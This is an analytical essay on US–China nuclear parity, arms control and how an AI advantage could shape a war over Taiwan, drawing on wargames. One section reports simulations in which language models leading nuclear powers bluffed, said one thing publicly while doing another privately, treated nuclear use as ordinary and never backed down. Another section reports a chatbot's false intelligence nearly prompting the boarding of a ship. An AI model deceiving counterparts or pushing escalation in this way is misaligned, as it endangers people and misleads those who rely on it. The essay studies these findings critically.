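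If the United States got better at finding missiles and intercepting warheads, and each warhead's chance of landing fell to 0.1 per cent, an arsenal of 620 would have only a 46 per cent chance of landing even one, compared with 97 per cent for an arsenal of 3,700. Extra warheads therefore insure a country against the other side's progress. In the Intriligator–Brito model, this is the reason to own more weapons than retaliation requires. A larger arsenal would give much less protection against a failure that affected the whole force at once.

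Neither calculation makes parity a turning point. China gains as much security going from 3,600 warheads to 3,700 as from 3,700 to 3,800. Lieber and Press also give parity no special importance. They would expect a larger Chinese arsenal to reduce America's hope of limiting the damage in a war and to give China more ways to use a few weapons, but these effects grow gradually.

Power transition theory predicts more danger as China's arsenal grows. A larger force might move China from what Kugler and Zagare call the pre-parity stage to parity. They would then worry about a dissatisfied China that no longer had to give way. China would probably reach parity in this sense with far fewer than 3,700 warheads, so the danger would not depend on equal totals. Organski would give less weight to the warhead count than to the growth of the two economies.

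Kroenig's theory of crises gives the most weight to which side has more nuclear weapons. If he is right, parity would end the US advantage in crises, but China would gain that advantage only if it had more weapons than the United States. The Hindustan Times article *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* similarly claims that, by trying to catch up with the two largest nuclear powers, China is acquiring weapons that coerce as well as protect. The statistical evidence for such an advantage is weak, as Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of threats and the disputes over Kroenig's data showed.

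Leaders may believe that a larger arsenal gives them an advantage even if it doesn't. Schneider warns that China will act on its own view of the military balance, whatever American analysts think of it. If Chinese leaders expected a larger arsenal to make Washington back down, they might take risks that the weapons did not justify. An American government that shared that belief might resist more firmly to prove it wrong. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) attributes the nuclear relationship between the two countries more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate strategy.

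### Two nuclear rivals and no treaty

The United States also has to consider Russia. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in February 2026 that the country could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers". Russia and China together already have about 5,000 warheads in their stockpiles, more than the United States has.

If the United States wanted only to be able to retaliate, it would not have to match the combined Russian and Chinese total. It would need enough surviving weapons to devastate both countries, even if they attacked together or one attacked after a war with the other. American submarines at sea make this much easier than the combined total suggests. But the United States also targets its rivals' nuclear forces, and each new silo adds a target. Assigning two warheads to each of China's 350 new silos would take 700, or about 40 per cent of those the United States deploys. Kristensen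 and colleagues expect the silos to significantly affect American strike plans, but add that the United States does not need to be able to hit them all at once.

If the United States insisted on having as many nuclear weapons as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on having as many as the United States, both could succeed only if China had none. Otherwise, each time one country added weapons, the other would have to add more, without end. Three-way parity is possible only if each government accepts that the other two together will have twice as many weapons as it has.

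No treaty now limits the size of the American, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenals. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. China was never a party to it. The United States has about 2,000 warheads in reserve. It could return some of them to missiles and bombers well before China could build the same number. Schneider complained in July that the United States had not yet increased the number of warheads it deploys.

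Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes the main result as a promise to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The three presidents also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985. The sentence comes close to summarising the theory of the nuclear revolution, but governments can endorse it without changing their forces. All five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

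The presidents did not agree on limits to their arsenals or set a timetable for the talks. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a mechanism for communication in crises. This could be useful even without an agreement on numbers. China has long refused to negotiate over its arsenal until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, but there is no sign yet that he has dropped it.

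Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. On his account, the offer would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times as many as China has. He said a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that reductions on that scale were hard for him to make. The United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to hold another meeting because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan.

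## How relative power still matters below the nuclear threshold

If China and the United States fought over Taiwan with only conventional weapons, better AI would help the side that had it, much as better ships or missiles would. The usefulness of an AI lead in such a war depends on how sure leaders can be that the war would stay conventional.

### Snyder's paradox

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder analyzed this problem in the 1960s, and scholars now call his conclusion the stability–instability paradox. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart had already expressed the idea in the 1950s, when he wrote that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*).

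Suppose two rivals each have a second-strike capability. Neither can gain from an all-out nuclear war, so neither will start one, and each knows this about the other. A threat to answer a small attack with a massive nuclear strike then loses most of its credibility, so a government planning a limited attack can expect its victim to fight back with conventional weapons only. The outcome will depend on which side has stronger conventional forces where they fight. Snyder concluded that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable it is at lower levels of violence.

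During the Cold War, this reasoning made American strategists worry that the Soviet Union would feel safe invading Western Europe. Many wanted more "coupling", their term for tying any conventional war there to a global nuclear war. In effect, they were asking for a less stable nuclear balance, although they avoided saying so.

Snyder also thought that if neither side could disarm the other, both would be less inhibited about using a few nuclear weapons. But he didn't think a limited war was sure to stay limited. A state that was losing a conventional war, or had suffered a small nuclear strike, might see waiting as more dangerous than striking first.

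If the paradox holds, the old dispute about equal and unequal power applies again to conventional war between nuclear powers.

### A firm ceiling or a shared risk

Political scientists read the paradox in two ways, a distinction Johnson takes from Christopher Watterson. In the more common reading, mutual vulnerability limits escalation because both sides know roughly what would provoke nuclear use and stay below that point, so a limited war carries almost no risk of becoming nuclear.

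The other reading is based on brinkmanship. Fighting at any level carries some risk of getting out of control, and the risk grows as the fighting does. Both sides share the danger, so a state can raise the risk to pressure its rival into giving way. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

Both readings predict small conflicts between nuclear powers, so their occurrence doesn't show which is right. Pakistan might have occupied the heights at Kargil because it thought its new nuclear weapons made the operation safe, or because it expected the danger to bring outside pressure on India to settle.

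The value of an AI lead depends heavily on whether the nuclear threshold is firm. If it is, a state that is likely to win a war below the threshold can attack without much fear of nuclear retaliation, and any AI system that improves its chances makes war more attractive. If the risk of nuclear retaliation instead grows with each step of escalation, a better chance of winning may not be enough to justify an attack.

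The formula from the earlier section on secure retaliation can show the difference, using invented numbers. In this example, the damage from full retaliation is still 10,000 and the losses from conventional fighting are still 20. The rival's retaliatory force is intact, and the prize is worth 1,000. The campaign consists of separate steps, such as a blockade or a strike on an air base, and each step has the same small chance of setting off a nuclear war.

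| Campaign | Attacker's chance of winning | Total chance of nuclear war | Highest chance at which attacking pays | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, 1% risk each | 50% | 9.6% | 4.8% | No |
| Ten steps, 1% risk each | 90% | 9.6% | 8.8% | No |
| Five steps, 1% risk each | 90% | 4.9% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Five steps, 2% risk each | 90% | 9.6% | 8.8% | No |

Under a firm ceiling, the risk would be zero in every row and attacking would always be worthwhile. With a shared risk, an AI lead that only raises the chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent does not make attacking worthwhile in this example. Attacking becomes worthwhile if AI also halves the length of the campaign, but not if the faster fighting doubles the danger of each step.

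The state that is behind in AI also has different options under the two readings. Under a firm ceiling, it can do little except give way or lose. If the risk is shared, it can still put pressure on the leading state, for example by moving nuclear missiles out of their garrisons. If the United States used its AI lead to defeat an invasion of Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have to choose between accepting the defeat and raising the risk of nuclear war. Their decision would depend more on how much they cared about Taiwan than on how good their AI was.

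### When insecure retaliation prevents conventional war

If conventional war is safer to start when nuclear retaliation is assured, it should be more frightening to start when retaliation is in doubt. Matthew Kroenig, whose study of crises found an advantage for the state with the larger arsenal, and the political scientist Robert Trager made this argument formally in a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015). In their model, either of two states can start a conventional war. If one does, both decide at the same time whether to launch a nuclear first strike.

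Once a conventional war has begun, a strong state that could destroy most of a weak state's nuclear weapons is tempted to do so. The weak state expects this and would rather fire its weapons than lose them. Anticipating that response gives the strong state another reason to strike at once. Both can see before the war that it would become nuclear, so neither starts it. If neither state is tempted to strike first, they can fight a conventional war without fearing that it will become nuclear, and they will do so when one of them is dissatisfied enough.

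How strong must the temptation be? In the model, a state that wins a war gets everything in dispute, which is worth 1. A state with a chance *p* of winning a conventional war that costs it *c* expects *p* − *c* from fighting one. If it strikes first with nuclear weapons, it wins with probability *b* and expects

*b* − *N*(1 − *b*)

where *N* is the cost of a nuclear war in which the first strike fails. With *p* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.1, the conventional war is worth 0.5. If *N* is 10, the state prefers a first strike only when *b* is above about 95 per cent. If *N* is 100, *b* has to be above 99.5 per cent. These values of *p*, *c* and *N* are invented, but they suggest that the restraint in the model appears only when a disarming strike is almost certain to work.

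Kroenig and Trager tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992, using a list of 46 militarised disputes. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. They found that a dispute in a given year was about ten and a half times as likely in a stable pair as in an unstable one, an increase of 950 per cent. They say the result held after controlling for other factors, and that they found no sign that states had made their forces secure because they expected conflict.

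This is weaker evidence about war than the size of the figure suggests, because the disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Kroenig and Trager's measure of stability, whether each state has a missile that can reach the other's capital, is also crude, because a state could lose such a missile in a first strike. Their alternative measure is whether one state has more than 75 per cent of the pair's warheads. The United States and China today are stable by the first measure, because each can reach the other, but unstable by the second, because the United States has about 86 per cent of their combined stockpiles.

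The model also leaves out chance. In it, nuclear war happens only when a government chooses to strike, which makes the model closer to the ceiling reading than to brinkmanship. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that the result can reverse if nuclear war can also start by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets worse. A conventionally superior state might then hold back for fear of escalation, which could encourage a weaker state to attack. In some other models, a nuclear advantage makes the state that has it more aggressive. Kroenig and Trager expect these cases to be exceptions, but say the question needs more work.

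According to this model, AI that threatened China's retaliatory force could therefore make a conventional war over Taiwan less likely. But it also implies that any war that did begin would probably become nuclear, so the lower chance of war is a poor reason to weaken a rival's deterrent on purpose.

### Johnson's case against the ceiling

The Pentagon judged in its December 2025 report on the Chinese military that China's strategic forces make its military more comfortable with conventional escalation, which is close to what Snyder's paradox predicts. The Pentagon's judgment is an American reading of Chinese thinking, but it fits the Chinese writings about a "nuclear shield" for a war over Taiwan.

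Such comfort makes sense only if Chinese officers believe there is some limit on escalation. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel interviewed Chinese strategists for an article published in 2019. They found that the strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, but were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. American experts worried more about accidental escalation but were more optimistic about keeping nuclear use limited. Each side could therefore take risks that the other did not expect.

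Johnson argues that the ceiling is an illusion and that AI will make it more dangerous to rely on. Modern war was already becoming faster, more precise and more complex, and Johnson thinks AI-enabled weapons speed up that trend and leave people with less control. Leaders with less time to interpret an attack are more likely to misread it, and may respond to a machine's action as though the enemy's government had ordered it.

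Johnson makes this case with two fictional wars in the Taiwan Strait. In the first, a chain of threats and counter-threats leads to a limited nuclear exchange that neither side intended. Johnson says the stories are meant to illustrate and test assumptions, not predict events. He chose fiction partly because there is little real evidence. No nuclear powers have fought a war with AI-enabled forces, and studies of the paradox rely heavily on India and Pakistan or on the Cold War superpowers.

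A story can refute the claim that the ceiling cannot fail by showing a possible path to nuclear war, but it cannot show that AI makes that path more likely. AI that identified targets correctly, or gave leaders a clearer picture of their own forces' actions, might reduce the risk of escalation. Johnson is more persuasive about overconfidence, because leaders are in most danger if AI weakens their control while they still believe they have it.

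### Language models in simulated crises

No AI-enabled war between nuclear powers has occurred, so some researchers have studied simulations in which language models lead imaginary countries. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

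On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. These did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described only in words, without numbers to show how serious each one was. Occasionally the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

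The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. Payne found that they treated nuclear use as an ordinary option, with no sign of the taboo that many scholars think restrains human leaders, although all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides had a record of doing what they said, conflict escalated faster. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence under pressure.

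Taken at face value, these results favour the shared-risk reading, because the models did not stop escalating at a ceiling. They also suggest that brinkmanship is a poor way to win concessions, since raising the danger usually made the opponent raise it too.

Payne also wanted to see whether the models behaved as power transition theory predicts for rising and declining powers. The design is poorly suited to testing the effect of an AI lead because it matched a technologically superior but conventionally weaker state against a conventionally dominant one with risk-tolerant leaders. A difference in how the two sides behaved could come from technology, conventional strength or attitude to risk.

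Two stronger reasons count against treating the models as stand-ins for presidents. A model has no family, city or political career to lose, and the fear of such losses is central to nuclear deterrence theory. The game also produced a winner every time, with 86 per cent of contests ending in a knockout, so it rewarded players for coming out ahead, whereas Brodie argued that coming out ahead in a nuclear war is worthless.

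The models were also very sensitive to how Payne set up the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. The 329 turns are also limited evidence because they come from only three models, each of which probably makes similar choices in similar situations.

Payne describes a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts handling the same simulated US–China crisis. He says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known of human reasoning. They are better evidence of what a model might advise a government to do than of how its leaders would act.

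### The Chinese ship

One incident suggests that officials can act on a chatbot's mistake without asking it for strategic advice. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a US intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

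According to the summary by The Indian Express, *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Officials looked more closely just before the operation was due to begin, discovered the mistake and did not go ahead.

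Some parts of the account are better supported than others. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), CNN's sources were all anonymous. Four said that the military had planned to intercept the ship, and two of those four said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. Two sources said that aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

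The claim that the report "almost started a war" is much weaker, because it is an opinion about what would have happened next. Report and The New Republic, in *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, attribute it to the same source who called the intelligence "entirely false", while The Indian Express attributes the two remarks to different people.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN before publication, but it later defended its "rigorous verification" of intelligence and its responsible use of new technology, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). This general defence does not settle whether the incident happened as CNN described. The later coverage relies on CNN's account, so it adds little independent support. It is reasonable to believe that the military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an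 AI error, but the evidence comes from one news organisation's unnamed sources.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary in The Intercept, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required many further decisions by both governments. In a similar case in 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such chemicals. Beijing was furious, but there was no fighting. A forced boarding during a war, with aircraft overhead, would have been more dangerous, though still a long way from a nuclear exchange.

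In CNN's account, US officials were trying to stop what they thought was a weapons shipment, not to test China's resolve or exploit a military advantage. The danger came from a mistake. That fits the shared-risk interpretation better than the idea that both sides can see a limit on escalation and stay below it.

The incident also casts doubt on the assumption that the side using more AI is safer. In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a strategy to give advanced AI tools to its three million military and civilian personnel. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how analysts use such tools, and one source said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports a warning that Shen Yi of Fudan University gave the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper,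 that the danger comes when speed takes precedence over checking. In the spring, officials had enough time to check the report before anyone boarded the ship, but they might not have enough in a war over Taiwan, with missiles already in flight.

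## What Taiwan wargames say about a military AI advantage

The United States and China have never fought a war over Taiwan with modern weapons, so most public evidence about how one might go comes from wargames. Teams play the opposing commanders, and a set of rules determines what happens when their forces meet. None of the main public games gave one side better AI and then replayed the war with equal AI on both sides. But the games show which conditions decided the outcome, and AI could change some of those conditions.

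### The invasion games of 2023

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian 2023) reports 24 runs of a wargame in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. Mark Cancian of CSIS and his co-authors based some rules on history. For instance, they used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could land troops. They based other rules on weapons data, such as how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airfield. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting.

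Every run opened with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers then began to cross the strait. In the three runs that used the assumptions the team thought most likely, the invasion failed because American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles sank the ships that supplied it. China lost at least 90 per cent of its amphibious fleet each time. About 30,000 of its soldiers were left on the island, holding about 7 per cent of its territory.

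The defenders also suffered heavy losses. The United States lost two aircraft carriers, between 7 and 20 other large warships, and between 168 and 372 aircraft. China lost 138 major ships and 161 aircraft on average, and Taiwan lost its whole navy.

Most of the other runs (18 or 19, as the study gives both numbers) used assumptions that favoured China, such as a late American start or a slow Taiwanese army. China did not clearly win any of these runs, but it clearly lost only three, and most of the rest were still undecided when play stopped.

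China won outright only when the designers removed something essential to Taiwan's defense. When the United States stayed out of the war, Chinese troops reached the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks. China also won when Japan stayed neutral and American bombers could not take part. In that run, the United States lost four carriers and 43 cruisers and destroyers.

| What decided the runs | What happened when it changed | What AI could do about it |
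|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's resistance | If Taiwan surrenders early, American help is useless. If its troops do not move for four days, China expands its beachhead | Speed up the army's response, or help China disrupt it |
| American intervention | Without it, Taiwan falls. A two-week delay lets far more Chinese troops land | Little, because a president decides |
| Bases in Japan | Without them, American fighters cannot take part effectively | Little, because the Japanese government decides |
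| Long-range anti-ship missiles | With fewer usable missiles, the defence is slower and costs more | Get more hits from the same stock |

In one run, the designers gave the United States both better pilots and better stealth fighters, but this had little effect. In the most likely scenario, about 90 per cent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them. AI would not have saved those aircraft by winning more air battles, but it might have saved some by helping crews disperse them sooner.

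The designers saw China fail in the first runs and then chose harder assumptions to find out what would change the result. A different choice of runs would have produced a different share of Chinese defeats, so that share is not an estimate of how likely China is to lose.

### Adding nuclear weapons

The same team later added nuclear weapons to the game. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) describes 15 runs, with 85 participants, of an invasion set in 2028. The China teams faced defeat on Taiwan in 12 games, and in seven of those they used nuclear weapons, typically between 12 and 30.

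In response, two American teams withdrew and left China holding part of Taiwan. One attacked China's nuclear forces, but enough of them survived to retaliate, and China again kept part of the island. One used nuclear weapons only against Chinese forces on Taiwan and restored the prewar status quo. Three struck Chinese cities, or military and economic targets inside them, and all three games ended in general nuclear war.

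The remaining case of nuclear use came from an American team that wrongly believed it was losing. Two China teams also opened their wars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to damage electronics. The study's count of eight cases seems to leave out these explosions.

These figures are weak evidence of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. The participants played military commanders, and the designers deliberately kept politics in the background. The rules for conventional combat also tended to give China early success followed by setbacks, which pushed most China teams into a crisis between the third and fifth weeks. The games are better evidence of what people do once in that crisis.

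### Blockades and submarine drones

By 2025 some wargame designers were asking whether China would invade Taiwan at all. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (War on the Rocks, 2025) describes an exercise at Syracuse University in which 25 experts spent two days planning the campaign from Beijing's side. The exercise raised doubts about the scenario that dominates American planning, in which China combines a huge landing with surprise attacks on American bases.

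A blockade is the main alternative to an invasion. *Lights Out* (Cancian, 2025) reports 26 games set in 2028, none of which allowed nuclear weapons. In 21 of them, the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, from Chinese coastguards boarding merchant ships to attacks on the Chinese mainland. Taiwan could defeat the coastguards on its own. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, China destroyed 40 per cent of the ships bound for Taiwan. Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about ten days, its coal in seven weeks and its oil in twenty.

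In the other five games, the players could escalate freely. According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025), most were reluctant to do so, but they kept making small escalations as signals, and their opponents responded with further escalation. The two navies fired on each other in all five games. Two games grew into a general war, in which American missiles struck mainland China and Chinese missiles struck Guam and Japan.

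The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* describes a two-day wargame in November 2025 that gave the American team AI-controlled underwater drones with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. A submerged drone can barely communicate, so software has to make most of its decisions. The drones did well at watching Chinese forces before the fighting, clearing mines and attacking in swarms at narrow passages. But they were vulnerable in the shallow, crowded waters of the Taiwan Strait, where an invasion fleet would be.

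The participants judged the drones useful but "not decisive". That judgment depends heavily on what the designers assumed the drones could do, because such drones are still in development and nobody has used them in combat. A single game also cannot separate the effect of the drones from the skill of the team that had them.

### Finding ships and choosing targets

A military needs to find enemy ships before it can sink them, and AI is well suited to searching large numbers of satellite images and radar returns. China has plenty of this data to search. The US Space Force said in 2025 that China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance, with optical, radar and radio sensors that make it easier to detect American carriers.

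Better tracking would probably help China less than this number suggests. Whether or not a game went well for China, its forces already destroyed any American surface ship that came near Taiwan. Air bases do not move, so China needs no AI to find them. The bombers and submarines that did most to defeat the invasion were harder to reach. The bombers fired from beyond the range of Chinese air defences, and satellites are of little use for finding submarines under water.

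Chinese ships would have to anchor off the invasion beaches for days while they unload, so finding them would be easier for the United States than having enough missiles to sink them. In every run of the wargame's most likely scenario, American forces fired their whole stock of about 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles within a week.

Software that assigns targets could help such a stock of missiles sink more ships. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 450 missiles has a one-in-four chance of hitting and that two hits sink a ship. That makes about 112 hits, enough to sink 56 ships if none are wasted. If crews who cannot see each other's attacks waste half their hits on ships that are already sinking, they sink 28. If better assignment cuts the waste to a fifth of the hits, they sink 45. Even perfect assignment would sink only 56 of the roughly 95 ships in China's amphibious fleet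 in the games. Sinking more would require more missiles or a better chance of hitting.

AI may matter most for the chance that a missile hits its target. The United States also had thousands of JASSM-ERs, cruise missiles with a longer range, but the designers were unsure how well these could hit ships at sea. Assuming that they could not was one of the changes that hurt the defenders most. The uncertainty is at least partly about guidance and up-to-date information on a moving ship's position, and software can improve both. If an American AI lead turned a large stock of land-attack missiles into reliable anti-ship missiles, it would change one of the four conditions that decided the games. This would still require sensors and data links that worked under jamming.

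Armed forces already use AI to choose targets. Maven, a Pentagon programme, picks out objects in images and passes them to the people who assign weapons, and NATO bought a version of it in 2025. It is much less clear how well Maven would work against an enemy that jams its data links and builds decoys.

The blockade study came closest to testing better software on the Chinese side. In one variant, China could fire 400 missiles instead of 200 at a convoy in its last hours at sea. The chance that a missile guided by ships' emissions would home in on the intended ship doubled from 33 to 66 per cent. China's commanders could also see the results of their first attacks before choosing the next ones.

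If every missile were of that type, about 67 of the original 200 would go straight for the intended ship, compared with about 267 of the 400. Doubling the missiles alone would give about 133, and so would the better seekers alone. Because the designers changed everything at once, it is impossible to tell from this variant how much the software contributed. A country could get the same improvement by building more missiles, and China has a lot of factory capacity.

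### Drones, networks and supplies

Cheap drones are the most visible use of AI in recent fighting. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) proposes that Taiwan meet an invasion with tens of thousands of drones. It draws on the war in Ukraine, where uncrewed boats have sunk large Russian warships and small drones have kept flying despite jamming. Long-range drones would attack the invasion fleet from 80 kilometres out and make its ships use up their defensive missiles. Closer in, sea mines would slow the landing craft so that other drones could hit them, and short-range drones would cover the last five kilometres and the beaches.

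The plan exploits China's limited capacity to land troops. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. China would need more than eight trips to match that, and its landing craft would come under attack on each one. But nobody has tried the plan, and Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to test and refine it.

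Better software can keep a drone on course when it loses satellite navigation, but it does not increase the supply of drones. Taiwan's drones are expensive because manufacturers have to avoid Chinese parts, and Taiwanese forces do not train enough with the drones. Unless American troops are already on the island, American drones have to come from far away. The extra range they need makes each one more expensive, so the United States can afford fewer.

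China is also preparing for drone warfare. International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026) describes Chinese pilots practising with simulated drone wingmen, but this isn't evidence of working squadrons. In the invasion games, air combat mattered less than whether aircraft survived on the ground, so drones that attack parked aircraft could matter more than drones that fly beside fighters.

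Cyber operations could affect Taiwan's resistance more directly. China might use them to cut power, confuse reservists or delay orders, and the invasion games suggest that even four days of paralysis would seriously harm Taiwan's defence. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a CSIS exercise in July in which members of Congress had to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. In *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the organisers of another exercise warned that China could disrupt civilian services and pressure Taipei without starting an open war.

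The results of both exercises depended on what their organisers assumed such attacks could do. AI can help an attacker find weak points faster, but it can also help defenders repair them, and power companies can often restore service within days. An attack on American infrastructure might also backfire by making a president more willing to intervene.

AI could also speed up planning. Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului*, a Romanian report based on The Telegraph, describes software from BladeAI, a start-up in the Chinese province of Shaanxi. The company published a simulated nine-stage campaign that first targets an early-warning radar, then Patriot missile batteries and two large air bases. It estimates that China could neutralise much of Taiwan's defence in 48 hours. BladeAI had advertised the sale of its target-identification module to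 a Chinese military academy, but has since removed the references. There is no public sign that the simulation reflects the Chinese military's actual plan.

The 48-hour figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because in the CSIS games China destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force even faster and still lost. It could not keep an army on the island supplied. Even if software produces a plan in minutes, a government still has to approve it, and much of the delay that hurt the defenders in the games came from political decisions to mobilise or fight.

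The physical limits on AI are clearest in logistics. Software could improve the order in which ships are loaded, direct spare parts to the crews that need them and help Taiwan ration its fuel. But the blockade study assumed that Taiwan would own only two liquefied gas tankers in 2028, and that only half of its sailors would be willing to run the blockade. The study recommended putting more tankers under contract, building larger fuel reserves and protecting power stations better. These measures cost money and take time, and AI is a poor substitute for any of them.

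### AI parity and the two kinds of campaign

If the United States and China had equally good AI, it would still help one side more than the other, because they would use it in different circumstances. If both became equally better at hitting ships, China would suffer more, because an invasion depends on ships staying near Taiwan for weeks, while much of the American attack comes from aircraft and submarines. In the invasion games, weakening the missile defences of every side's ships had a similar effect, greatly increasing the rate at which Chinese ships sank.

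In a blockade, Taiwan is the side that depends on ships. China could attack the convoys with aircraft and with missiles from its own coast, so the same improvement on both sides would hurt Taiwan. AI parity could therefore make an invasion less attractive to Beijing and a blockade more attractive. This shift would not be especially safe, because players in the free-play blockade games quickly began to shoot.

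A Chinese AI lead would have to protect the landing ships to rescue an invasion, for example by helping their crews intercept more missiles. But warships in the games ran out of interceptors even though the rules assumed that each one worked very well. A Chinese lead would be more useful earlier, if it helped to paralyse Taiwan's army or slow the American response. An American lead has a more obvious use, because better guidance might let the United States use thousands of its existing missiles against ships.

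Parity would probably also make the outcome harder to predict. Planners can count ships and missiles, but neither government can easily measure how well its software will perform against an enemy trying to fool it. In the invasion games, results varied more when the designers changed more assumptions at once, and untested AI on both sides would change several.

Whether this deters China's leaders or tempts them to attack depends on how sure they are that their AI works. Suppose they would attack only if they saw at least a 70 per cent chance of success, and that AI could make the true chance either 30 or 70 per cent. Leaders who thought the two equally likely would see a 50 per cent chance and wait, but leaders whose generals were sure that the software worked would see a 70 per cent chance and attack. This overconfidence is close to the mistake that Kugler and Zagare thought could start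 a war at parity, and a simulation that predicts success in 48 hours could encourage it.

A large American lead should strengthen deterrence, but only if Beijing knows about it and believes it is real. Governments keep their best military software secret, and demonstrating it gives the enemy a chance to find countermeasures. Chinese official sources have reacted angrily to American talk of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones, but they apparently doubt that the Pentagon can field them in time.

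### Whether a decisive victory makes nuclear use likelier

In the 2024 games, the side that used nuclear weapons was the one that thought it was losing. China teams saw defeat on Taiwan as a possible threat to Communist Party rule, and many gambled that a few nuclear weapons could reverse it. This fits the earlier point that an American AI lead could improve the United States' chance of winning a conventional war and also increase the risk of a nuclear one.

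The size of the American nuclear arsenal did little to stop the China teams. They knew the United States could devastate China, and Cancian reports that they accepted the risk whether they faced 300 American weapons or 1,000. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* uses the same 15 games to argue against a larger arsenal. Real leaders might be more cautious than the players, who were not risking their own cities.

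The speed of a Chinese defeat may affect the risk of escalation as much as its scale. In the two invasion games with assumptions that favoured the defenders, the Chinese fleet took such heavy losses in the first three days that few troops got ashore. Participants thought escalation might have been least likely in those games, because China had no large army ashore to rescue. This was only an impression from games that did not include nuclear weapons. If it is right, an AI lead that stopped an invasion at sea would be safer than one that let China land an army and then cut it off.

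A Chinese lead in AI would put the pressure on Washington. By the end of the first week of the nuclear games, the United States and Japan had typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships. Two American teams concluded they were losing, although the people running the game thought the war was going as expected. One team accepted a bad settlement and the other used nuclear weapons. AI that showed commanders accurately how the battle was going could have prevented both mistakes, but a confident, wrong assessment from AI could cause more of them.

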